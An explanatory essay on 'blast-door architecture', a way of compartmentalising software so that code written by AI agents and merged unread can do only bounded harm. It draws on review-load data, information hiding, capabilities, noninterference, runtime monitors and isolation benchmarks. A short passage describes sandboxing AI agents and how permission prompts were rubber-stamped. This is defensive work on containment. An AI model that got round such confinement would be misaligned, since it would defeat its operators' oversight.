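# Blast-door architecture: compartmentalising software so that changes can be bounded without reading them

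## What it means to bound a change without reading it

Blast-door architecture is a way of building software so that a faulty change can do only limited damage, no matter who wrote it or whether anyone read it. Interest in it has grown because coding agents, AI programs that write and edit code from a short instruction, can now produce more code than their teams can read. An unread change is one that a team merges or releases without a person reading its code.

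A small online shop, for example, has a backend that runs on the company's servers. It calculates prices, takes payments and keeps records, while the customer's browser or phone app displays the results. Programmers divide a backend into modules, pieces of code that each do one job. This shop has five: web (which receives requests from browsers and sends back pages), cart, discounts, payments and accounts. Anyone who wants to alter the code opens a pull request, a proposal that lists exactly which lines would change. In code review, a colleague reads those lines and approves them or asks for something different. An approved change "merges" into the main codebase, and a release then makes the new version available to customers.

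Suppose an agent rewrites the discounts module one afternoon. The automated tests pass, the change merges, and by evening customers are using the new code, though nobody has read it.

### Why reading has become scarce

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). These are AI companies describing themselves, but the volume of code is rising elsewhere too. Developers on GitHub merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month in 2025, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025). GitHub's chief technology officer gave a 2026 figure of 90 million a month and named agents as the cause, according to *Ninety Million Pull Requests*, a post in the newsletter Basil's Workshop.

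*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look inside a single company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests per head within twelve months. The researchers had the firm's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers took up the AI tools in different months, the researchers could compare each person's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same in those months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, and the study's more cautious estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46.

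The number of pull requests at the firm grew by a factor of 3.1 while its pool of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also left fewer written comments, on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%. The share they approved without comment stayed at around half.

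The obvious measures of quality barely moved. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call "essentially flat", and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, not that the reading had been unnecessary. A merge rate means little once reviewers have become lenient or automatic, and neither measure detects outages, defects that nobody has noticed yet, or code that is getting harder to maintain. A revert rate also counts a change that misspelt a label the same as one that stopped sales for a day, and a few bad changes can do a lot of damage. Futurism's *A Grim Truth Is Emerging in Employers' AI Experiments*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon managers told engineers that "gen-AI assisted changes" may have contributed to major outages of its shop.

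Evidence from open-source projects is harder to interpret. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests produced jointly by a person and an AI tool closed without explicit review. But in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human work. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agent pull requests get more or less independent review than human ones depends on how that developer is classified. There is firmer evidence that each reader has more to review where a company pushes hard for output, but it would be wrong to say that people everywhere have stopped reading.

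In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, describes a pull request so large that no single reviewer could grasp it, and colleagues who had begun to click "Approve" by reflex. Boonstra also thinks the ratio of bugs to code stays constant as output speeds up. This is one engineer's judgement, but if it is right, a team that doubles its output also doubles the number of bugs it writes, and has less attention per line to find them.

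### Correctness and the worst case

A reviewer of the new discounts module would check whether the code is correct. Does the 10% coupon take off 10%, does it apply before or after tax, and do only the customers who qualify get it? Somebody has to read or test the code to find out.

One can work out the most harm the discounts module could do without opening it, by checking what the surrounding system permits it to do. If the module cannot write to the customer accounts table, it cannot delete an account, whatever its two thousand lines contain. *The blast radius principle* (2026), a post about the commands that AI tools propose to run on a programmer's machine, recommends working out the most damage a command could cause before approving it, as well as checking whether it looks right. The same practice suits code that will run for years.

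A boundary only limits the worst damage a change can do. However strong the boundary, the discounts module can still calculate the wrong price, and finding that error still takes tests and sometimes someone reading the code.

In The Phoenix Architecture's *The Gradient of Trust* (2025), the programmer Chad Fowler calls the two sides of this distinction code trust and architectural trust. Code trust is confidence that a given piece of code is correct. Architectural trust is confidence that the whole system is shaped so that correct code is easy to write and failure is survivable. A team can have either without the other, because flawless functions can interact disastrously, and mediocre functions can sit in a system where types, tests and monitoring catch most of what goes wrong. Fowler advises writing as much as possible as small functions with fixed kinds of input and output and no side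 effects, and moving the rest to the edges, where failure can be "cheap, contained, observable, and reversible". Architectural trust therefore covers more than containment, since half of the advice is about making mistakes rarer. Fowler argues from experience and offers no measurements.

Heavybit's essay *Write-Only Code* goes further and predicts that no human will ever read a large and growing part of the code in commercial use. It calls this write-only code, a term it credits Waldemar Hummer of the software company LocalStack with helping to coin. It proposes that teams track "code reading coverage", the fraction of running code that people have read, and deliberately lower it where they can do so safely. People would still read the most critical parts and answer for failures. The forecast comes from a firm that invests in makers of developer tools, though some companies already merge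 code that nobody reads.

Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, allows only three cases in which nobody needs to read the code: a proof of concept, software for one's own use, and a cyberattack, where the risk falls on somebody else. He argues that owning software depends on understanding it, and that people cannot hand that understanding over to AI. Containment does not answer this objection. It limits the damage a bad discounts module can do, but still leaves the shop with nobody who knows how its discounts work. Agarwal and colleagues likewise note that review has long spread knowledge and trained newcomers as well as caught defects. A company that relies on boundaries instead of review has to spread knowledge and train newcomers some other way, or do without.

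### Reach, exposure and time to undo

The worst that a change can do depends on what it can touch, how many people it affects, and how long the damage lasts.

A change's reach is the set of code, data and outside services it can affect. In the simplest version of the shop, all five modules run as one program and share one database password. The discounts code needs the contents of the cart and the coupon the customer typed. But a change to that code has the whole shop in its reach, because the code can also read every customer's address, rewrite old orders, call the card processor, and use up the memory that the other four modules need.

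To shrink that reach, the team can turn the module into a compartment, a part of the system that can affect the rest only through a declared set of calls and data, called its interface. Here the interface needs only one call, in which the cart sends a list of items and a coupon code and receives an amount of money. The discounts module gets no database password of its own, following the rule of least privilege, which gives each component only the permissions its task needs.

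Harm can still pass through the interface. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (2026) gives an example from FFmpeg, a widely used video program, with its decoding library in a separate compartment. The library could still crash the main program by passing it a bad memory address, which the main program used without checking. In the shop, the discount needs a similar check, so suppose that the payments module rejects any discount below zero or above 20% of the price.

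Exposure is the number of users a change affects before someone stops it. It is largest when a shop gives every customer the new version at once, and far smaller when the shop starts with 2% of its customers and watches the results.

Time to undo runs from the moment the fault takes effect until someone has repaired the damage. Putting the old code back may take a minute. Refunding customers whom the shop overcharged takes days or weeks, and no one can make a leaked address private again. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), a proposal for managing code that agents write, makes a similar distinction to decide who may approve a change: "Authority follows blast radius and reversibility".

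To see how the parts combine, suppose the shop takes 500 orders an hour at £40 each, and the faulty module gives away as much as the system allows.

| Limits in force | Orders affected | Most the shop can give away |
|---|---|---|
| None; six hours until someone switches the module off | 3,000 | £120,000 |
| Discounts capped at 20% | 3,000 | £24,000 |
| The cap, and only 2% of customers on the new version | 60 | £480 |
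| The cap, the 2%, and an automatic switch-off after 15 minutes | 2 or 3 | about £20 |

Nobody had to read the module to work out these sums, but they cover only the money given away. If the module hangs and the cart waits for it, customers cannot check out, so the shop needs another rule, such as charging full price when no discount arrives within a second.

The multiplication also depends on reach already being narrow. If the discounts module regains access to the accounts table, a release to 2% of customers can copy every customer's address on the first request. Limiting the release then protects very little, and switching the module off after 15 minutes does not help because the addresses have already been copied.

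### The words for these boundaries

"Blast door" is a figure of speech for any enforced boundary that stops a fault from spreading. Software engineers have no agreed definition of it. The closest established term is "blast radius", the most damage that a faulty change or component can cause. ExplainThis' *What is Blast Radius?* (2026) traces that term to the physical reach of a bomb and describes how it became common in backend work as systems grew larger and their parts more intricately interdependent. Heavybit's essay uses its own variant, "slop radius", for how far unintended behaviour can spread before it is detected or contained.

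Researchers use "compartmentalisation" to mean applying least privilege to the components of a program, so that an attacker who takes over one of them is less likely to endanger the others. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, limits the term to divisions within one program, such as an application or an operating-system kernel. Compartments are defined more broadly here, because a shop's backend may also have boundaries between programs, between servers and inside the database. Engineers who run large services speak of bulkheads, after the watertight walls in a ship's hull. They give each part of a system its own fixed supply of memory or connections, so that one part cannot use up what the others need. Fortress imagery is older still in software design. O'Reilly's *1.3. Typical Technologies*, an extract from a book on "software fortresses", describes firewalls as walls and databases as strongboxes,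 and also includes guards.

People also use "blast radius" for a different problem, how to confine an agent while it works. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes sandboxes (closed-off environments for running code), virtual machines and limits on network connections, all of which restrict what Claude agents can do during a session. Anthropic turned to these partly because asking users for permission had worked badly, with users approving roughly 93% of requests. These limits apply only while the agent is running. The discounts module it leaves behind runs later, on the shop's servers, with whatever permissions the shop gives it, so even an agent in a perfect sandbox can write a module that leaks addresses once it goes live. A company that uses agents therefore has to confine the agent and the code it writes separately.

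### What someone must still read

A boundary works only if whatever enforces it is correct. In the shop, this means the 20% check in payments, the database permissions, and the settings that decide which customers get the new version and when to switch it off. These make up the trusted core, the small part of a system that enforces the boundaries and that someone must still read or prove correct. If the agent can raise the cap to 100% in the same pull request that rewrites the discounts, the cap doesn't limit what that change can do.

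*The Spec Growth Engine* sorts changes along these lines. A person must approve in advance any change to the system's basic rules, any new outer boundary, and any change that breaks an existing interface. The agent may add a smaller boundary or add to an interface without prior approval, and a person reviews the change afterwards. Changes inside a module need no human involvement. Under that scheme, the shop could merge its new discounts module without anyone reading it, provided the single call to it stayed the same and the agent did not change the checks in payments.

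## What theory can guarantee about unread code

A team that merges its new discounts module unread relies on what it knows about everything around the module. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have worked out which such facts support firm conclusions. Some of their results show which other modules can stay as they are when one changes, and others rule out certain behaviour. All of these results hold only under certain conditions, some of which an unread change can break.

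### Hiding decisions inside modules

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), Parnas asked where one module should end and the next begin. His example was a small program that makes a keyword index. It takes lines of text, produces every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the shifts in alphabetical order.

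Parnas divided this program in two ways. His first design followed the order of the work, with one module each for reading, shifting, sorting and printing, and a fifth to run the other four. These modules worked directly on shared tables in memory. In his second design, only a line-storage module depended on how the lines were laid out in memory. Other modules had to call it to get a character, specifying the line, word and position. Parnas then listed five decisions that a programmer might later reverse, and compared how many modules each reversal would affect in the two designs.

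| Decision reversed | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory at once | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | Shifting, sorting, printing | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list in advance | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

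The second design follows a principle Parnas called information hiding. Each design decision is hidden in one module, so a programmer can change that decision without editing the other modules. This works as long as calls to the module still return the right results, but nobody knows whether they do if the change is unread. If the new line storage returns the wrong characters, the sorting and printing modules will produce wrong output too, even though no one has edited them.

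Information hiding also does not restrain a running program. Parnas notes that his two designs could be identical after assembly, because they differ in how programmers divide the work. If all the modules share one memory, a faulty sorting module may be able to overwrite the stored lines under either design. He also argues from one small program, which he says a good programmer could write in a week or two, and he says his judgement that the second design is easier to understand is subjective.

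Parnas recommends keeping a data structure in the same module as the procedures that read and change it. He also recommends that an interface reveal as little as possible, and he faults his own shifting module for fixing the order in which it delivered the shifts when its users needed only to find each shift once. The shop's discounts module returns a sum of money. If it returned its table of coupon rules instead, the cart would depend on the table's layout, and any change to that layout could break the cart.

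### Counting what a change can affect

Parnas could count the affected modules by hand. For larger systems, researchers use a dependency matrix, also called a design structure matrix, which has one row and one column for each module. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if module *i* depends on module *j*, and 0 otherwise. *Empirical evidence for code modularity*, a blog post about a 2007 study of one commercial program's fifteen-year history, describes how multiplying the matrix by itself uncovers indirect dependencies. The product has a positive entry in row *i*, column *j* whenever module *i* depends on some module *k* that depends on module *j*.

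Repeating the multiplication finds longer chains. Once no new links appear, setting every positive entry to 1 gives the transitive closure, a table of everything each module depends on at any distance. Propagation cost is the share of entries in this table that are 1, which equals the average share of modules that a change to one module could affect.

In the shop, web depends on cart and accounts, cart depends on discounts and payments, and payments depends on accounts. Each module also counts as reaching itself.

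| This module depends on: | web | cart | discounts | payments | accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| web | itself | directly | through cart | through cart | directly |
| cart | | itself | directly | directly | through payments |
| discounts | | | itself | | |
| payments | | | | itself | directly |
| accounts | | | | | itself |

The table has 13 filled entries out of 25, so the propagation cost is 52%. The discounts column shows that a change to discounts could affect three of the five modules, namely web, cart and discounts itself.

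Now suppose the discounts module keeps a database table of current offers, and the payments module reads that table to print the offer's name on the receipt. Payments now depends on discounts, so the closure has 14 of 25 entries, or 56%, and a change to discounts can affect four of the five modules. A tool that builds the matrix from imports (the lines in which a file names the other modules it uses) would still report 13 entries, because payments never imports discounts.

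*A design structure matrix approach for measuring co-change-modularity of software products* addresses this weakness by measuring which files programmers tend to change together, on the grounds that this history captures logical and hidden dependencies as well as visible ones. A module newly written by an agent has no such history, so it is better for the team to forbid the shared table than to rely on detecting it later.

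The matrix also follows influence in only one direction. It shows which modules might misbehave because they rely on the changed code, but it leaves out the damage the changed code can do through the calls it makes, which depends on what the system permits. For example, a faulty web module could call accounts to delete a customer, but the matrix counts a change to web as affecting only web because no other module depends on it. *Hidden Structure*, by Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, maps a large sample of software releases with the same kind of network, and a low score in such a map is not evidence that a module can't do harm.

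### Permissions and references

The standard source on permissions is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It sets out eight design principles, including least privilege, the rule that leaves the discounts module without a database password. Saltzer and Schroeder valued this rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the amount of code to read when someone suspects that a program has misused a privilege, because investigators need to examine only the programs that hold it. If only the accounts module can write to the accounts table, investigators tracing a corrupted address need to examine one module instead of five.

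Some of their other principles explain how to build the part that does the enforcing. A system should deny access by default and list what it allows. A mistake in that list blocks someone who needs access and will soon complain, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions can let something through unnoticed. The system should check every access, and the trusted core that does the checking should be small, because ordinary use rarely exposes an unwanted way in and someone has to inspect the core line by line. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, because nobody had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws.

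They also show why today's list of permissions isn't enough to tell who could eventually gain access. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever open a certain file, one has to check whether he has access, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who is allowed to change it, and so on. In the shop, that chain includes any unread pull request that can edit the file granting access.

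Capabilities offer another way to control access. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket", and anyone who presents the ticket may use the object it names. In an object-capability language, the ticket is a reference, which one piece of code uses to call another. Code can get a reference only by creating the object or by receiving the reference from other code. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, describes the same rule for open files in Unix. A program can't gain access to an open file by guessing its handle and has to inherit the handle or receive it from another program.

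This rule lets us work out a module's reach without reading its code. We start with the references that the shop hands to the discounts module, add any that those objects could pass on, and repeat until we find no new ones. If discounts starts with only a read-only list of coupons, and the list gives out nothing except coupon details, the module can read coupons and return an answer to its caller.

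This argument doesn't apply to most web backends as they stand. In ordinary server-side Python or JavaScript, any module can get access to files and the network by importing the standard libraries for them by name. A team has to remove that access first, with a restricted form of the language or with isolation at run time.

### Noninterference

A module that holds no reference to the accounts table might still get information from it or alter it through another module that holds one. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines what it would take to rule out every such route. It models a system as a machine with a set of users, who may be people or running programs. Each user's commands can change the machine's state, and each user sees some output.

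Let *w* be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let *out*(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after the machine has carried out *w*. For a group of users *G*, let *w* − *G* be the same sequence with every command from *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with another group *H* if

*out*(*w*, *u*) = *out*(*w* − *G*, *u*) for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*.

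If *G* does not interfere with *H*, nobody in *H* can ever tell whether *G* has done anything. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands to create, change and delete the file do not interfere with a user, that user will always be told that the file does not exist, whatever other people have done with those commands.

In the shop, the modules can take the place of the users. Suppose accounts saves a customer's address, discounts works out a coupon, and accounts then displays the address. If discounts does not interfere with accounts, deleting the coupon step leaves the displayed address the same. This has to hold for every possible sequence of steps, including ones in which discounts does something no programmer intended.

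The equation fails between discounts and cart, as it should, because coupons are meant to change the total. Goguen and Meseguer handle this case with a policy they call channel control, under which two groups may affect each other only through a named set of commands. For the shop, the policy would require cart's output to stay the same if everything discounts does were deleted, except returning a discount when cart requests one. This gives a mathematical meaning to a compartment with a declared interface.

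Noninterference is also more precise than the dependency matrix. Goguen and Meseguer complain that chaining together all potential flows leaves analysts with many cases that cannot occur but still need study. Suppose accounts changes how it stores phone numbers, and payments only reads billing addresses from it. The matrix marks payments, cart and web as affected because each depends on accounts. With noninterference, the team can state that commands which change a phone number do not affect what payments receives, and then try to prove it.

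A proof of this kind can cover code that nobody has read, provided the proof is about the system that runs the code. A proof that an operating system keeps any two programs apart holds for every discounts program that will ever run on it. Goguen and Meseguer suggest proving such statements by induction over the system's commands, which means showing that no single command can break the rule. They add that when the proof is about a design, someone must also show that the system's code carries out that design.

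What a proof guarantees also depends on the exact wording of the theorem. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the noninterference statements used for a range of formally verified systems and found that they differed, often in small ways that make it harder to tell what each proof means for security. A company that buys a verified isolation layer can leave the layer's code unread, but somebody should read the statement that its makers proved.

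Goguen and Meseguer leave several problems out of their theory, including how a system establishes who its users are and what people can infer from information they are allowed to have. The second gap affects the shop because Discounts needs access to the contents of the cart, and someone who sees nappies in it can infer that the customer probably has a baby.

### What a type alone rules out

A function's type describes the kinds of data it takes in and returns, such as a whole number or a list of words, and many languages check types before a program runs. Wadler (1989) opens *Theorems for free!* by asking the reader to write down a function and tell him its type, but to "be careful not to let me see the function's definition". He then states a theorem that the function must satisfy, having seen only its type.

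The trick works for polymorphic functions, which have to work in the same way for every type of data. Take a function *choose* of type

∀X. X → X → X.

For any type X, *choose* takes two values of type X and returns one value of type X. Whoever writes *choose* can't know whether X will be prices, addresses or photographs, so the code can't inspect the values, alter them or make new ones. Well-Typed (2015) notes in a tutorial on the method that such a function can only return its first argument or return its second.

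Wadler's method turns this intuition into a proof. It yields the following theorem for *choose*, where *h* is any function that converts values of one type into values of another:

*h*(*choose*(*x*, *y*)) = *choose*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*y*)).

Converting the chosen value gives the same result as converting both values first and then choosing. Now test *choose* once, on a type whose only values are *left* and *right*, and suppose it returns *left*. Take any other pair of values, *p* and *q*, and let *h* turn *left* into *p* and *right* into *q*. Then

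*choose*(*p*, *q*) = *choose*(*h*(*left*), *h*(*right*)) = *h*(*choose*(*left*, *right*)) = *h*(*left*) = *p*.

One test therefore establishes, without anyone seeing the code, that *choose* returns its first argument for every pair of values of every type.

Wadler's first example is a function that turns a list of X into a list of X, for any type X. It can rearrange, repeat or leave out items, but it can't base those choices on the items' values. By the corresponding theorem, changing each item before applying the function gives the same result as changing each item afterwards. A function that drops the odd numbers from a list breaks this rule. Given 1, 2, 3, it returns 2, and adding one gives 3. Adding one to each number first gives 2, 3, 4, from which the function returns 2 and 4. Wadler explains that this is not a counterexample, because the function works only on whole numbers and therefore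 has a different type.

The shop could use this to limit what information its discounts module can use. The cart module could pass it a list of items of an unknown type X, instead of full item records, and a function *price* that converts an X into a sum of money. Parametricity, the general result behind Wadler's theorems, then guarantees that two carts with the same list of prices get the same discount for the same coupon. The discounts module can't charge more for nappies, because nothing it receives distinguishes nappies from any other item at that price.

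Parametricity does not guarantee that a function returns the right answer. Wadler points out that the theorem for the function that returns the first item of a list also holds for the one that returns the last. The discount is an ordinary sum of money, a type the module can inspect and calculate with freely, so parametricity does not limit its size.

The guarantee also depends on the language. Wadler proves his results for a small mathematical language in which functions only compute answers and always finish. Adding unrestricted recursion, which allows a function to call itself forever, weakens the theorems. Adding a built-in test for whether any two values are equal breaks some of them, because a function could then treat lists with repeated items differently. Wadler shows that the equality test causes no problem if a function's type must declare that it uses the test, as in Haskell. In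 Python, a function can look up the type of any value it receives and can write to a file, so these theorems don't apply to unread Python code.

### Why limits act while the code runs

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, establishes that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A program that reads each change and decides whether it is harmful therefore cannot always be right, though it would be simpler than compartmentalising the software.

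A similar argument shows that no checker can always tell whether a program would do a particular kind of harm, such as deleting an account. Suppose one could. For any calculation that doesn't touch the database, we could write a program that runs the calculation and then deletes an account. That program deletes an account only if the calculation finishes, so the checker could also tell whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every calculation.

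Neither result rules out proofs about a particular program or checkers that err on the side of caution. A type checker, for example, rejects some programs that would have run without trouble. Similarly, a rule that discounts code may not import the database library also blocks harmless uses of the library. Such checks can run before a merge, but they provide certainty only by rejecting some good code.

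The alternative is to let the code run and stop it when it tries to break a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* list what such a monitor needs. It must get control at every event relevant to the policy and block any event that would violate it, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. The shop's 20% cap fails the last condition if discounts runs in the same memory as payments and can overwrite the number 20.

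Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, rules that a given bad event must never happen. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result as two requirements. The sequence of actions in a single run must be enough to tell whether that run obeys the policy, and a run that obeys the policy must also have obeyed it at every earlier point.

| Rule for the shop | Can a monitor enforce it by halting the program? |
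|---|---|
| Discounts never writes to the accounts table | Yes, by stopping the first attempt |
| Discounts gives away at most £500 a day | Yes, by keeping a running total and stopping the order that would exceed it |
| Every customer who pays eventually gets a receipt | No, because at any given moment the receipt could still be on its way |
| The discount never depends on the customer's address | No, because one run can't reveal what a different address would have produced |

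The £500 rule shows how much a monitor with a memory can limit losses. A 20% cap on each order still allowed a faulty module to give away £24,000 in six hours. With a daily limit as well, the module can give away at most £500 for each day the fault goes unnoticed. But once it reaches that limit, honest customers can't use their coupons until the next day.

The rule about addresses is a noninterference rule, which compares what happened with what would have happened under a different input. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* argues more generally that security properties are too subtle to capture by simply outlawing certain behaviours. The shop can instead enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check, such as never letting discounts see an address in any form.

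A monitor that can change or add actions, as well as halt the program, can enforce more than safety properties. For example, if no discount arrives within a second, the payments component supplies the missing answer itself and charges full price, whereas halting would leave the customer unable to pay.

### Harm that breaks no rule

Suppose the new discounts module returns a 100% discount on every order, and payments has no cap on discounts. The shop would then give away its stock. Neither the dependency matrix nor a proof of channel control would reveal the fault, because the module uses only the call it is allowed to use, touches no data outside its compartment, and returns a valid sum of money.

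A cap of 20% stops that fault but lets through a module that gives everyone 20% off, which costs up to £8 on a £40 order. The team could make payments look up the coupon and confirm that the discount matches it, then add the rules on which customers qualify and whether the discount applies before or after tax. But payments would then be calculating the whole discount itself, and somebody would have to read that code. A boundary check saves reading only while it is simpler than the code it checks, and a simpler check usually accepts some wrong answers. Every boundary has this limit, because any module allowed to give useful answers can also get them wrong.

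Harm can also come from a trusted component that acts on somebody else's request. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from the time-sharing company Tymshare. The company kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)* recounts that the compiler had permission to write to any file in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, as the output file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing data.

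Least privilege alone would not have prevented this, since the compiler needed to write in that directory and the user's own permissions were correct. The compiler had no way to specify that it was using the user's authority for one file and its own for the other. UT Austin teaches a remedy in which a separate launcher with limited authority opens the output file and passes the compiler the open file instead of a name. The compiler can't receive the billing file this way because the launcher can't open it. The shop would have the same problem if payments saved receipts under a file name supplied by discounts, since discounts could supply the name of the price list.

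Access control looks up who is asking, while object capabilities require the requester to hand over a reference. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two are fundamentally different, so a team can't treat them as two ways of writing the same permissions. They also gave what they describe as the first formal definition, within a programming language, of freedom from confused deputy attacks.

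Most of the theory also leaves out the memory and processor time that modules on one server share. Every function in Wadler's basic language always finishes, but he notes that the language can express Ackermann's function, which for the inputs 4 and 2 gives a number 19,729 digits long. A discounts module could therefore satisfy every theorem about its type and still run for so long that customers abandon the checkout.

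Information can also leak through shared resources. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function includes everything the system tells its users, but they acknowledge that users may learn things in other ways, which they don't try to describe. For example, if discounts runs more slowly whenever payments is busy, it can use the delays to estimate how many people are buying.

Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* illustrates the resulting choice with a shared bathroom. Housemates can avoid learning when the others shower only if each has set hours, but then the bathroom sometimes stands empty while somebody waits. If the shop reserves a fixed quarter of its processor time for the discounts module, the other modules can't use that quarter even when no customer has a coupon. If the modules share processor time freely,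 the discounts module can slow the checkout down and can detect from its own delays how busy the checkout is.

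## Measurements of isolation between components at run time

The shop's five modules start out as one process, which is a running program with its own memory. Engineers can isolate the discounts code from the rest at run time in several ways, which differ in what enforces the boundary, what the two sides still share, and how much overhead each call across the boundary adds.

### From one process to separate machines

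Language-level isolation keeps all components in one process and relies on the programming language to separate them. Object-capability languages, for example, limit code to the references it holds. A call across the boundary is an ordinary function call with almost no overhead. Both sides still share the process's memory and processor time, and a bug in the language runtime can expose everything in the process to either side.

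V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, can run many "isolates" in one process. Each isolate has its own memory, and isolates exchange data only through the surrounding program. Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on its own servers, puts hundreds or thousands of isolates in a single copy of its runtime. A flaw in V8 could therefore expose many customers at once. So could Spectre, a family of attacks that read off-limits memory by exploiting the way processors run instructions ahead of time.

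Software fault isolation puts the checks into the machine code. A compiler translates the component so that every read and write stays within one region of memory, which works even for code in an unsafe language such as C. The usual form today is WebAssembly, a portable instruction format. *Accelerating QUIC Encryption in WebAssembly Using WASM-SIMD* (2026) explains that a WebAssembly module has its own "linear memory" and interacts with the host program only through functions that it explicitly imports and exports. A module can't open files unless the host gives it a function for doing so. When the cart calls discounts, the runtime copies the list of items into discounts' memory, runs the exported function and copies the answer out. A newer standard, the Component Model, lets two modules declare the types of data they exchange and supplies the copying code. The components still share a process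 and a processor, and the boundary holds only if the compiler and runtime are correct.

The kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the processor's memory hardware together give each process its own set of addresses. A call between processes becomes a message that the kernel carries. But splitting a program into processes this way protects only its memory. Two processes under the same user account can normally open the same files, including the one that holds the shop's database password.

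A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files and the network, and can cap their memory and processor time. Calls between containers usually travel as network messages. Containers share the host's kernel, as *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) points out, so a bug in that kernel may let code escape its container. Some teams add a tool such as gVisor, which, according to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), intercepts a program's requests to the kernel.

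A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's virtualisation features and a small program called a monitor separate it from the host, so an attacker who takes over the microVM's kernel still has to get past the monitor to reach the host. MicroVMs on the same host share its processors, disks and network connection. Calls between them go over the network.

This order, from weakest to strongest, roughly shows how hard each boundary is to break. What the code behind a boundary can reach depends just as much on the access the team gives it. A discounts module that runs in a microVM but holds the database administrator's password can do far more damage than one that runs in a WebAssembly sandbox with no imports.

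### Delay, memory and start-up time

*SoK*, the survey of compartmentalisation by Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, reviews 211 research works and 61 deployed systems, but excludes containers and virtual machines. It explains why comparing the overhead of a single switch between compartments can mislead. A program's total overhead depends on how often calls cross between compartments and how much data they carry, and therefore on where the team draws the boundary. Measurements of whole programs are more useful because they capture this total.

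Firefox provides one. A web browser relies on outside libraries to decode images, sound and video, and a flaw in any of them could give a malicious page control of the program that displays it. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues built RLBox, a framework that moves such libraries into sandboxes, and tested it in Firefox on a sample of popular and unpopular websites. In *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer (Extended Version)* (2020) they report these costs:

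| Type of sandbox | Extra time to show a page | Extra memory while content loads |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault isolation | 3% | 25% |
| Separate processes | 13% | 18% |

Neither type of isolation noticeably affected video or audio. The separate processes used less memory but added about four times the delay. A browser makes many small calls to its libraries, so it is a hard test for any boundary with high overhead per call. The difference should be much smaller for a shop that makes one call per checkout.

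Newer measurements of WebAssembly distinguish the time added by calculating inside the sandbox from the time added by moving in and out of it. *Accelerating QUIC Encryption in WebAssembly Using WASM-SIMD* reports that, on a standard set of numerical programs, fast WebAssembly runtimes take up to 20% longer than ordinary compiled code on Intel-type processors and up to 35% longer on Arm ones. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) reports a smaller slowdown, 5.36% on average, for a matrix calculation divided into components. Passing data between components accounted for much of that slowdown, and its share shrank as the matrices grew.

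*WasmLens* (2026) reports that a single crossing takes 1.6 microseconds. Its test application finds a driver by asking one after another until one accepts. The researchers lowered each driver's chance of accepting, which increased the number of calls without changing the rest of the work, and measured how much time each extra call added. They attribute the 1.6 microseconds to the adapter code that the Component Model puts between components. However, *WasmLens* is a tool for monitoring these calls, so the figure may include some monitoring time. The calls also carried little data, and larger messages would take longer.

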